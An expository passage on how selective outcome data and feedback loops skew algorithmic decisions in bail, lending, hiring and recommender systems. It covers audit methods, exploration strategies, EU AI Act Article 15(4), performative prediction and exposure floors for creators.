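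The auditor can then estimate the misconduct rate among the people whom even the most lenient judge detained. Out of 100 defendants, that judge releases 90, and 28.8 of them commit misconduct. If releasing all 100 would lead to 34 cases, the 10 detained people would account for 5.2 of them, so nearly half would not have committed misconduct. If the line instead bends upward and reaches 36%, the detained people would account for 7.2 cases. Raising the estimate for all defendants by 2 percentage points therefore raises the estimate for the detained people by 20 points.

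Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which a rotating calendar had spread among 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They then asked whether a machine-learning algorithm would treat people with the same true risk alike. For people who would commit misconduct, the share that the algorithm would release is

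ρ / μ,

where μ is the share of the group who would commit misconduct and ρ is the share who would do so and whom the algorithm would also release. Extrapolation gives both numbers. The result is 0.226 / 0.346, or 65%, for white defendants and 0.213 / 0.436, or 49%, for Black defendants. The gap was much smaller among people who would not commit misconduct. Averaged over everyone, the algorithm would release white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same true risk, although it had no data on race.

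The missing outcomes had little effect on that estimate. Using only released defendants made the gap just 1.2 points smaller, perhaps because the city's judges released 73% of defendants. The missing outcomes affected the predictions more. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) presents a model that corrects for them and removes racial differences in its inputs among people with the same true risk. Its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional model's, but it may face a legal challenge because the adjustment explicitly uses race.

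Extrapolation works only if cases are assigned nearly at random and some decision-makers serve almost everyone. Decision-makers can also differ in skill, not just leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which one judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. Their overall rates are 59% and 51%, so a researcher who saw only those rates might think the first judge was just slightly harsher and miss that the judge was more accurate. Arnold and colleagues don't assume that stricter judges detain everyone whom lenient judges detain, but they assume that the trend across judges continues beyond the data.

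If every decision-maker rejects a group, an auditor has no outcomes for that group from which to extrapolate. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating experts' consistent rejection in such cases as a sign of a bad outcome. This is reasonable if the experts' agreement reflects real knowledge, but if they share a mistake, the method treats that mistake as data. An organization that automates its decisions with a single model and a single cutoff has the same problem, because it loses the variation between decision-makers that would have helped it check those decisions.

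### When past bias makes a group look better

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can overrate the people whom the bias kept out.

Suppose two groups of job applicants have identical résumés, and half of each group interviews well. Of those who interview well, 80% would succeed in the job, compared with 40% of the others. A manager hires everyone in the first group but is biased against the second and hires only those who interview well. The data include the résumés and group membership but not the interviews. The model's predictions then depend on what it learns to predict:

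| What the model predicts | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only people the manager hired | 60% | 80% |
| Success, counting everyone else as a failure | 60% | 40% |
| Whether the manager would hire the person | 100% | 50% |

The true success rate is 60% in both groups. A model trained only on hires favors the second group because the manager held that group to a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal* and prove that the more biased the manager is against a group, the more the model favors it. The other two models reproduce the manager's bias.

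A simulation using New York police records of street stops showed the same pattern. It varied the simulated police's bias by deleting the results of some searches. When the simulated police were more biased against Black people, models trained on the remaining search results rated Black people as less risky. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, rated Black people as riskier.

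Bias reversal requires selective labels, a decision-maker who holds one group to a different standard, and useful information that the decision-maker sees but that isn't in the data. It disappears if a manager hires nobody from that group, because the model then has no results from the group to learn from. Redlining may not produce it either, since lenders who refuse a whole neighborhood aren't picking out its best borrowers. If the model can't use group membership, past discrimination can raise or lower the group's ratings. An auditor who finds past discrimination therefore has to test whether the current model rates the group too low or too high.

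### Serving a random sample

The strongest check is to serve a random sample of the rejected people, treat them like everyone else, and record all their outcomes. Because chance decides who gets the service, the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about what earlier decision-makers knew. Recommender systems can use random holdouts of content for a similar purpose.

The sample has to be large enough. In the 200-person example, group A responds 30% of the time, and the service wrongly believes that B responds 20% of the time. Imagine the same rates in a service with many thousands of clients. To show that B does better than A's known rate, the auditor needs roughly

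n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

people from B, where p₀ is the rate to beat and p₁ is B's true rate. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| B's true response rate | People the auditor needs from B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 |
| 40% | 136 |
| 35% | 534 |
| 33% | about 1,470 |

The original sample of 10 was far too small. If B's true response rate is 20%, the service loses 68 units by contacting 136 people in B instead of A. If the rate is 40%, the service gains 50 units a month by moving 100 monthly contacts from A to B.

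These numbers assume that the auditor already suspects B. If B makes up 5% of rejected people and the auditor samples rejected people at random, reaching 136 people from B takes about 2,720 contacts. Sampling each group separately is more efficient, but testing many groups produces more false alarms. With 20 groups, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% raises the requirement from 136 to about 289 people per group, or nearly 5,800 in total. Measuring uplift also takes more people, because the auditor needs a comparison group. Distinguishing a 40% rate with contact from a 30% rate without it takes about 281 people who are contacted and 281 who are not.

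Serving people at random is sometimes too slow or plainly wrong. A borrower can take years to default on a mortgage, and no hospital should choose at random whose life support to continue. In such cases, auditors may have to rely on existing variation in who gets served, or on experts' judgments of what would have happened, though the experts may share the pessimism that the audit is supposed to test.

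### Which audit finds which problem

A random sample exposes an untested error because the people in it respond better than predicted. It won't expose a self-fulfilling prediction if neglect has already lowered the true response rate to the predicted one, as in the version of the example where B's rate falls by a tenth each month.

To find the damage, the auditor has to vary who is neglected. When the service starts ignoring B, it could keep contacting a random half of the group. After one month, the contacted half would respond at 40% and the ignored half at 36%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,800 people in each half. After seven months, the rates would be 40% and 19%, and about 60 people in each half would be enough. If the service has already ignored people for a long time, the trial has to last long enough for them to recover, and some may never do so.

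Even a long trial can fail if it covers too few people. In Coate and Loury's model, guaranteeing a few workers fair consideration wouldn't change what other workers expect, so the trial would have to change the policy for whole towns or occupations.

No test of accuracy can show that a system has the wrong objective, because its predictions may all be correct. The auditor needs a separate measure of what the service is for, and has to use that measure to compare people to whom the system gave equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with chronic conditions. If the records undercount illness in people who rarely see a doctor, the auditor may have to examine a sample of low-scoring patients directly.

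| Audit | Untested error | Self-fulfilling prediction | Misaimed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage log | Shows where to look | Shows how long neglect has lasted | Shows who goes without |
| Limits on missing outcomes | Can prove some errors | No help | No help |
| Lenient and strict decision-makers | Can estimate the error if some of them serve the group | Little help unless people keep the same decision-maker for a long time | No help |
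| One-off random sample | Finds it | May wrongly support the prediction | No help |
| Long random trial | Finds it | Finds it if neglect is still reversible | No help |
| Separate measure of need | No help | No help | Finds it |

### What EU law will require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems to prevent possibly biased outputs from influencing the data the system later takes in, or to limit that influence as far as possible. They must also address any such loops with suitable measures.

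The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The leasing trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This could help auditors, who often can't compare groups without sensitive data such as ethnicity.

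A lender whose rejections determine its next training data fits Article 15(4)'s description of a feedback loop well. But the article applies to systems that "continue to learn", and it's arguable whether that includes a model that stays fixed until its developer replaces it with a retrained version, even though the loop works the same way. Article 15(4) also wouldn't cover a misaimed objective that excludes people without any loop.

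The provision also doesn't name a test. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate it. A developer could report excellent accuracy for the people a system serves and have no evidence about anyone else. Regulators could close much of that gap by asking developers for a coverage log with every accuracy figure and, where a trial would be safe, for outcomes from a random sample of any group the log shows the system never serves.

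## Serving some people in order to learn about them: exploration in recommenders and hiring

A one-off random sample can show that a prediction is wrong. An optimizer that chooses again every month can also sample regularly to keep testing its low predictions. The main methods use different rules for whom to try and when to stop.

### Three rules for trying the less promising group

The simplest method is a fixed random trial. In the 200-person example, the service could reserve 10 of its 100 monthly contacts for random members of group B. It estimates that a contact earns 0.5 units in A and nothing in B, so the trial appears to reduce earnings by 5 units a month. But B's true response rate is 40%, so about 4 of the 10 respond each month. After three months, the service's records on B show an average of 14 responses from 40 contacts, or 35%, and the service ranks B above A. Contacting all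 of B then earns 50 units a month more than contacting all of A.

Bad luck can delay this. There is a 29% chance that B's estimate is still no higher than 30% after three months, and a 12% chance after six.

The trial can be worthwhile even if B is probably a poor prospect. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that B's true rate is 40%, and otherwise it is 20%. A three-month trial then loses 7.5 units on average but gains about 8 units a month afterwards, so it makes up the loss in about a month. It isn't worthwhile for a service that will close in three months, because the gains come only after the trial ends.

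A fixed trial contacts people in B equally often whether the service has 10 records on the group or 10,000. An *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, instead ranks each group by the top of its confidence interval, so groups with little data get a bonus that shrinks as the data grow. With the same 90% interval as before, B's top is 59%, so the service contacts everyone in B the next month. If 40 of them respond, B's estimate rises to 38% and B stays ahead. If only 20 respond, the top of B's interval falls to 32%, still just above A's 30%. A second month with 20 responses lowers the top to 28%, and the service goes back to A after giving up 100 units.

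*Thompson sampling* uses chance more gradually. The service keeps a probability distribution for each group's true response rate. For every contact, it draws a random value from each distribution, picks the group with the higher draw, and later updates that group's distribution with the result. If the service initially considered every rate equally likely, then after 2 responses from 10 contacts there is a 31% chance that B's rate is above 30%, so about 31 of the next 100 contacts go to B.

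The table shows how many people in B each rule would contact if the results matched the true rate.

| Rule | Month 1 | Month 2, if B's rate is 40% | Month 2, if B's rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random trial | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Upper confidence bound | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | 31 | 74 | 8 |

With the two random methods, an auditor can also estimate later how everyone would have responded, by using each person's known chance of being contacted to reweight the results.

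### Why ordinary tests make exploration look bad

Recommender systems constantly receive untested options. A new video has no viewing record, and ranking models rely heavily on such records, so a model may rank the video too low for anyone to see it. This lack of data on a new item, creator or user is called the *cold start* problem.

Viewers can lose out too. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated recommenders that retrained on behavior they had influenced. The simulated users' choices became more alike without becoming more useful to them.

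A video platform can explore without much harm to viewers, since a dull video wastes only a little of their time. But companies usually judge a change by an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. Suppose users of the new version sit through nine dull videos and then a cooking video they like. The ranking system records their response and starts recommending the cooking video to both groups. Exploration then looks like a loss in the test, because both groups benefit from the discovery but only one had to watch the dull videos.

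Su, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Long-Term Value of Exploration*) solved this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms by splitting the videos as well as the users into groups. Users in each group could see only their own group's videos, so a discovery in one group couldn't benefit the other.

The share of new videos tested has to match the share of users who test them. Suppose a million new videos each need 100 trial views, and 5% of the platform's users can supply 5 million views. That is only 5 views per video if all the new videos are tested, but it is enough to give 5% of them the 100 views they each need.

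The comparison group used the platform's ordinary system. The other group's system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos that resembled what the user had watched before. Once a video received a set number of positive interactions, it could no longer appear in those slots. The researchers counted only later interactions, so a video couldn't succeed just because the platform was still promoting it.

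| Positive interactions after the promotion ended | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase of about 50% at all three higher levels suggests that exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. If the extra videos had been weaker than the rest, the increase should have been smaller at the highest levels.

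To test whether a larger choice of successful videos makes viewers happier, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, the drop was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden, and the loss grew over time. This supports the idea that exploration helps viewers by enlarging the catalogue, but hiding established videos isn't the exact reverse of discovering new ones. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

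Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that the information is valuable. They trained one model on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who hadn't, then used each in the same ordinary recommender. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and the difference grew over three months.

Exploration doesn't always visibly hurt short-term results. When the researchers added Thompson sampling to the ranking system, even an ordinary six-week A/B test showed more satisfied users. But the number of videos reaching 100 positive interactions in a week rose by only about 5%, far less than with reserved slots.

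### Finding where new content gets lost

Pinterest, where users save and share images called Pins, began rebuilding its recommendation and search systems in 2024 to give new content a better chance. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. The team considered splitting the catalogue as Su and colleagues had, but decided this would take too many resources across Pinterest's many types of content. Splitting it would also give users in the test a smaller catalogue, worsening their experience and distorting the results.

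Instead, they set up a long-term *holdout* of users who see only content created before the experiment began. Everyone else also sees newer content, but the system randomly removes an equal amount from their catalogue so that both groups have the same number of items to choose from. The difference in how much the two groups use Pinterest measures the value of the new content.

Large recommenders first decide which items to index, then retrieve a set of candidates for each user, and finally rank those candidates. For each stage, Pinterest's engineers check how much of the input is new and how likely new items are to get through. If 30% of the candidates were new but only 3% of the top results were, for example, the fault would probably be in the ranking. Ranking was once the problem for the recommendations that appear beside a Pin, while search was losing new content earlier, during retrieval.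 More exploration during ranking can't help items that were dropped before that stage.

Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that the models underrated new content, and that they could correct this directly. Some descriptions of an item take time to compute, so new items lacked them, and filling the gaps with a standard default had put those items at a disadvantage. The engineers used typical values instead. They also hid parts of older items' popularity records during training so the models would rely more on an item's content.

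For the remaining uncertainty, they added a bonus to an item's ranking score:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions).

Impressions are the number of times the system has shown the item, α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets how fast it shrinks. If β is 1, an item with 99 impressions gets a tenth of the bonus that an unseen item gets.

Together, these changes contributed to a 350% increase in impressions of new content. The number of creators and other content providers with a sizable audience nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. Measured against the holdout, the gain in successful sessions from new content grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere.

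Correcting the models seems to have increased engagement with little-seen content more than the exploration bonus did. In the recommendations beside a Pin, better features for the ranking model raised this engagement by 18.5%, while the simple bonus raised it by 3.1% and a more advanced version added another 5.3%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate launches, but it suggests that a platform should look for avoidable bias before adding more trials.

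The holdout doesn't isolate the value of exploration, because some new content would have found an audience without help. It is still unusually good evidence for this field. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that had tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or with live users. Just over half of the 24 measured only performance, so they couldn't show whether the remedy had made the system fairer.

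### Creators who expect no audience

So far, the quality of new content has been fixed, but creators decide how much work to put into it. In a theoretical model by Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, a new creator chooses a quality μ, the chance that a viewer will like the work, before the platform has shown it to anyone. The creator's expected payoff is

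α × μ × (m + H × P(μ)) − c(μ).

Here α is the creator's share of the revenue, m is the number of early views the platform normally gives a newcomer, and H is the much larger number that follows if the work passes an early test. P(μ) is the chance of passing, and c(μ) is the cost of the effort.

If m is small and better work barely improves the chance of passing, extra effort isn't worthwhile for newcomers. They then produce weaker work, so the platform tests them even less. The low prediction becomes self-fulfilling, and the platform's data will support it.

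Nguyen proposes guaranteeing newcomers a number of views and publishing the standard they have to meet. Suppose a creator gets 10 guaranteed views and passes if at least 3 viewers like the work. Raising the chance that each viewer likes it from 20% to 30% then raises the chance of passing from 32% to 62%. If the standard were 8 out of 10, the chance of passing would stay below 0.2% in both cases, and the creator would have little reason to try harder. The guaranteed views should come as early as possible, because creators care less about later rewards. The platform can also pay a bonus for passing.

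In Coate and Loury's job market, one employer's experiment usually wouldn't encourage workers to train. But a creator usually knows which platform the work is for, so one platform can change the incentive by itself. The platform has to make the guarantee public, because creators can't respond to a trial they don't know about.

Nguyen's paper does not test this on real creators. Su and colleagues found that the gap between their two groups widened over time because creators in the exploration group produced more videos that attracted an audience. That fits the theory, but they didn't investigate why those creators produced more of them.

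### Interviewing unusual applicants

Hiring is a harder test of exploration, because an interview costs much more than a video view. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

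The researchers trained a conventional model on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire them. A second model started with the same predictions but added an exploration bonus, so that an applicant's score was

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

The applicant's features are x, the average features are x̄, and V measures how much each feature varies in the training data. The bonus is largest for applicants whose features are rare in that data. With a single yes-or-no feature and 1,000 past interviews, the bonus for an applicant with the feature would be about ten times as large if 10 interviewees shared it as if 500 did.

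Both models then selected as many applicants from 2018 and early 2019 as the recruiters had. The researchers also tried the exploration model without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and the conventional model with a quota that roughly matched the mix of applicants.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
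| Exploration model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration model without demographic data | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Conventional model with a quota | 19% | About 10% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The exploration model more than doubled their share of interviews compared with the recruiters, though it wasn't designed to favor them. They tended to have rarer combinations of features. When the model had no demographic data, its exploration bonus shifted toward Asian applicants with unusual work or educational backgrounds, and their share of interviews rose from 43% to 63%. Exploration therefore favors people who are unusual in the data, and they aren't always the people an employer has neglected.

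The quota did badly because it required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee in every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of who had applied. The exploration model could choose several from a strong batch and none from a weak one.

The study was not a live trial, so Li and colleagues had to estimate whether the company would have hired the applicants its recruiters rejected. They based these estimates on similar applicants who got interviews. This method is more reasonable here than in many settings because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the data.

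As a check, the researchers compared lenient and strict recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applications at random. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired 8.5% of those the exploration model scored highly and 6.3% of the rest. The difference favors the model but is well within the margin of error, so the evidence that the model would choose better than recruiters depends mostly on the other comparisons.

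The results also don't show that exploration improved hiring. The conventional model had a higher estimated hiring rate, and neither model visibly learned anything over the 16 months. The benefit of learning appears only in a simulation that made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed. The exploration model detected the change much sooner than the conventional one, which rarely selected Black applicants and so gathered little data about them. In similar simulations where a minority group's prospects got worse, the exploration model sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

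The decision to hire someone is also the company's own judgment of quality, so if its interviewers are biased, both models learn to predict that bias. The researchers had performance ratings for fewer than 300 of the people hired, too few to settle whether the models chose better workers.

### Who pays for a trial

An applicant who fails an interview loses an afternoon, but a borrower who defaults on a trial loan may be in debt for years and have trouble borrowing again. The lender keeps the information, and later applicants get most of the benefit. When the budget is fixed, a trial also means passing over someone with a better prediction. In the 200-person example, every 10 contacts with B mean 10 fewer with A, and about 3 of the 10 people passed over would have responded.

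The organization that wants the information should carry as much of the risk as it can. A lender could start with a loan of $500 instead of $5,000 and agree not to report a default to credit bureaus. This would provide weaker evidence about larger loans, since someone who can repay $500 might struggle with $5,000, but a default would do far less damage.

Medical trials have a stricter standard, normally requiring the patient's informed consent and genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If 2 out of 10 patients in group B responded to a treatment, there would still be plenty of uncertainty about how well it works for that group, but a long record of failures would leave little. This favors methods that try the treatment less often as evidence accumulates over a fixed random trial, which could go on giving people a treatment that almost certainly doesn't work for them.

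### Treating similar people differently

Random trials also mean that one applicant can get a loan while another with an identical file is refused, purely by chance. This is a real drawback, particularly if the lender can't explain the decision without admitting that it chose at random.

A strict cut-off avoids that problem but creates a similar one. It can accept an applicant with a predicted 50.1% chance of repaying and reject another with 49.9%, even though no model is that precise. When it wrongly rejects a whole group, it treats the members equally only in the sense that all of them are rejected. When there isn't enough for everyone and the evidence doesn't distinguish between two people, giving each the same chance is arguably the fairer form of equal treatment.

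In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that if a strict cut-off excludes people worth approving, a new model can fit the resulting data as well as possible and still lead to the wrong decisions. They therefore propose *stochastic policies*, which give every type of applicant some chance of approval.

In their setup, a loan earns 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c if the borrower defaults. Suppose c is 0.8, and a lender gives each of 1,000 applicants below its old cut-off a 5% chance of a loan, so it makes about 50 loans. If 45 borrowers repay, the lender earns 5 units and learns that roughly 900 of the 1,000 would have repaid, so approving all of them would have earned about 100 units. If only 30 repay, it loses 10 units but has good evidence that its caution was justified.

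A platform can sometimes make trials more even without leaving the result to luck. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) modeled users who follow a new creator only if that creator is better than those they already follow. If the platform happens to show a creator after a star, that creator therefore gains fewer followers than an equally good one shown first.

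One proposal is to show every possible pair of creators, in both orders, to equal groups of users. With three creators and 60 users, the best creator ends up with 40 followers, the second with 30 and the third with 20. In simulations, each creator ranked at least as high in popularity as in quality in at least 80% of runs. With ordinary recommendations, the least fortunate creator did so in fewer than 60%. The method worked less well on platforms where some creators already had an unfair lead, and the model assumes that users agree about quality.

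### Reaching people whom random trials miss

Random trials rarely reach a small group, as Chien and colleagues' lending example showed. If the group is visible in the data, the lender can set aside a few trials for it, or use a rule that gives a bonus to people with rare features. Neither works if the data don't record what sets the group apart.

Better targeting can also reduce the number of failed trials. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large short-video platform in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*. Their system cancels a trial view if the viewer's predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average satisfaction rate. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about that average, so the cutoff is lower when a video has had few viewers. In a hypothetical case where every satisfaction rate starts out equally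 likely, the cutoff would be about 7% if 3 of the first 10 viewers were satisfied, and about 21% if 30 of the first 100 were.

The filter cut trial views by 20%, while the number of videos the platform could recommend grew by 10%. A trial can thus fail because the platform chose the wrong audience. But the filter relies on the platform's existing predictions of who will like what. If those predictions are wrong about a group of viewers, the filter can stop the trials that would have exposed the mistake.

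Recourse, or telling rejected applicants how to get accepted, lets people supply the missing evidence themselves. Suppose a lender requires 50 points and gives one point for every $100 in savings and two for each year in the same job. An applicant with 44 points could save another $600 or stay in the job for three more years. The lender should work out which option is realistic, and shouldn't suggest changing something the applicant can't control, such as age.

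This avoids drawing lots and can reach a small group without the lender having to identify it. But it puts the work on the person the lender may have misjudged, and someone with no spare income can't save $600. The lender can at least promise to accept anyone who makes the change within a year, even if it has retrained its model by then. The lender also needs evidence that the change makes repayment more likely, because in one of Chien and colleagues' simulations, following the advice made applicants worse risks.

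If the model rejects people because of a feature they can't change, recourse can't help them, and the lender still needs trials. Neither method helps people who have stopped applying unless the lender finds them first.

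## Designing the objective so that exclusion does not pay

A short trial won't help a group once the low response rate predicted for it has become its actual rate. If the service in the 200-person example has ignored group B until B's response rate really is 20%, somebody has to change what the service maximizes before it will contact B again. The simplest way is to change the period over which it counts results.

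### How far ahead the optimizer counts

Suppose regular contact would raise B's response rate by 5 percentage points a month until it is back at 40%. Each contact in A earns 0.5 units throughout.

| Month of contacting B | B's response rate | Payoff per contact | Difference from contacting A | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
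| 4 | 35% | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 40% | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

An optimizer that counts only the current month never makes the switch, because the first month would lose half a unit per person whenever it began. But the switch breaks even in month five and gains half a unit per person every month after that. With 100 people in B, the service would be down 75 units at worst and up 350 after a year, if A's rate doesn't fall while the service ignores A.

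If the service discounts future months instead of ignoring them, the switch is still worthwhile as long as it values each month at more than about 74% of the one before. No normal interest rate discounts the future that steeply. A more common obstacle is a deadline, such as election day for a campaign or the end of a contractor's contract.

A longer horizon helps only people who would eventually be profitable to serve. If B recovered only to 32%, the switch would not break even until month 11. If B stopped at 30%, the switch would never break even, however long the horizon.

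### Why retraining can settle on a bad policy

The service also has to know that B would recover, and it won't learn this from ordinary retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a policy that looks best in the data it generates from one that is best.

Let θ be a policy and D(θ) the mix of people and outcomes that results from using it. The loss ℓ measures how badly the policy does on a case Z. The *performative risk* of a policy is its average loss on the data it brings about:

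PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A policy is *performatively optimal* if no other policy has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average loss on the data from D(θ), with those data held fixed. Retraining on data from a stable policy returns the same policy.

The 200-person example has two stable policies. If the service always contacts A, B's response rate stays at 20% and A looks like the better choice. If it contacts B for long enough, B's response rate reaches 40% and B looks better. The second policy earns twice as much, but a service that starts with A will keep contacting A, even if it has perfect data on both groups' current response rates.

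Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable policies to echo chambers. An organization can easily check that its policy is stable by retraining and seeing whether anything changes, but it can't easily check that the policy is optimal, because its data don't show how people would behave under a different one. Accurate predictions don't show that the policy is optimal either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictions that shape outcomes and are still computationally indistinguishable from them, meaning no practical test could tell the two apart.

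Retraining can also lead a system away from a good policy. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable policy can be the worst one available. Their abstract example could describe an outreach team that sets its effort in a neighborhood between 0 and 10. The team earns effort × demand − effort² / 2, and demand settles at 0.8 times the effort. At full effort, demand is 8 and the team earns 30. The team then retrains as if demand were fixed at 8, calculates that an effort of 8 would earn 32, and cuts back. Demand falls to 6.4, and the team earns only 19.2.

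| Round | Effort | Demand that results | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

Each cut in effort is the best response to the latest data, and the system keeps cutting until it puts no effort into the neighborhood. That is the only stable policy, even though it earns less than any other.

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining works well. It converges to a single stable policy if ε < γ / β, and every optimal policy is then within 2Lε / γ of the stable one. Here ε is how far the data move when the policy changes, and γ is how sharply the loss curves. β is how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and L is how strongly they affect its size. When people barely react to the policy, the stable and optimal policies nearly coincide. In the outreach example, ε is 0.8, β and γ are 1,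 and L is 10, so retraining converges. But the bound on the distance is 16 on a scale that goes only to 10, so it doesn't rule out any policy on the scale.

Miller and colleagues propose estimating how people react to different policies and choosing the best policy accordingly. The outreach team could try an effort of 10 and then 5, see demand settle at 8 and 4, and infer that demand rises with effort. But *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that people's behavior can depend on the whole history of earlier policies. In that case, one month of contacting B would wrongly seem to justify giving up. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, the people in the sample fulfill a prediction while the wider population does the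 opposite.

Better data and faster computers don't remove the problem. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) prove in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* that when users gradually leave a system that predicts badly for them, retraining it for accuracy with unlimited data and computing power tends to leave only one group of users. Several groups can coexist more easily when data or computing power is limited. At an equilibrium, the system is equally accurate on average for every remaining group, so a fairness check of current users would not detect that other groups had left.

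### A minimum audience for every creator

An organization can also require a minimum level of service for everyone, whatever the predicted payoff. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates the benefit and the danger of this requirement with a hypothetical platform that has three creators and shows each user one of them. The table gives each creator's value to each group of users, on a scale from 0 to 1.

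| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the platform gives everyone their favorite, groups 1 and 2 see Creator 1 and group 3 sees Creator 2. But creators in this example tend to quit if they reach fewer than 21 people, a tenth of users. Creator 2 reaches only 10, so it almost certainly leaves. Group 3 then sees Creator 1 and gets a value of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

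Suppose the platform guarantees each creator 30 viewers, an *exposure floor* high enough to keep nearly any creator. Creator 2 gets 20 viewers from group 2, who each lose 0.5. Creator 3 gets 30 viewers, who see nothing of value and each lose 0.9. Nearly three-quarters of the viewers' total loss therefore comes from promoting creator 3, whom hardly anybody wants.

De Pasquale and colleagues compare this with an *opportunity floor*, which guarantees each creator an audience in proportion to the creator's total value to users. The totals are 182 for Creator 1, 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3. If the floor is set at half of each total, Creator 2 gets about 30 viewers and Creator 3 gets half a viewer on average.

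| Policy | Viewers of Creators 1, 2 and 3 | Total value to users | Average value in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, at first | 200, 10, 0 | 189 | 0.9 |
| No floor, after Creators 2 and 3 quit | 210, 0, 0 | 182 | 0.2 |
| Exposure floor of 30 viewers | 150, 30, 30 | 152 | 0.9 |
| Opportunity floor of one half | 180, 29.5, 0.5 | 179 | 0.9 |

The opportunity floor keeps Creator 2 on the platform without much waste. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness measures can improve a platform's overall performance over time, but in this example the total is slightly lower with the floor (179) than after Creator 2 has quit (182), because group 3 gains 7 and everyone else loses about 10. A platform that counted all users equally would therefore let Creator 2 quit, however far ahead it planned. If group 3 had 20 people instead of 10, keeping Creator 2 would raise the total.

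An exposure floor can still be the better choice if Creator 3 is the only source of a certain viewpoint or would improve with an audience. An opportunity floor also relies on the platform's estimates of value, so if the platform underestimates Creator 2 and never tests that estimate, it would lower both Creator 2's ranking and Creator 2's guarantee.

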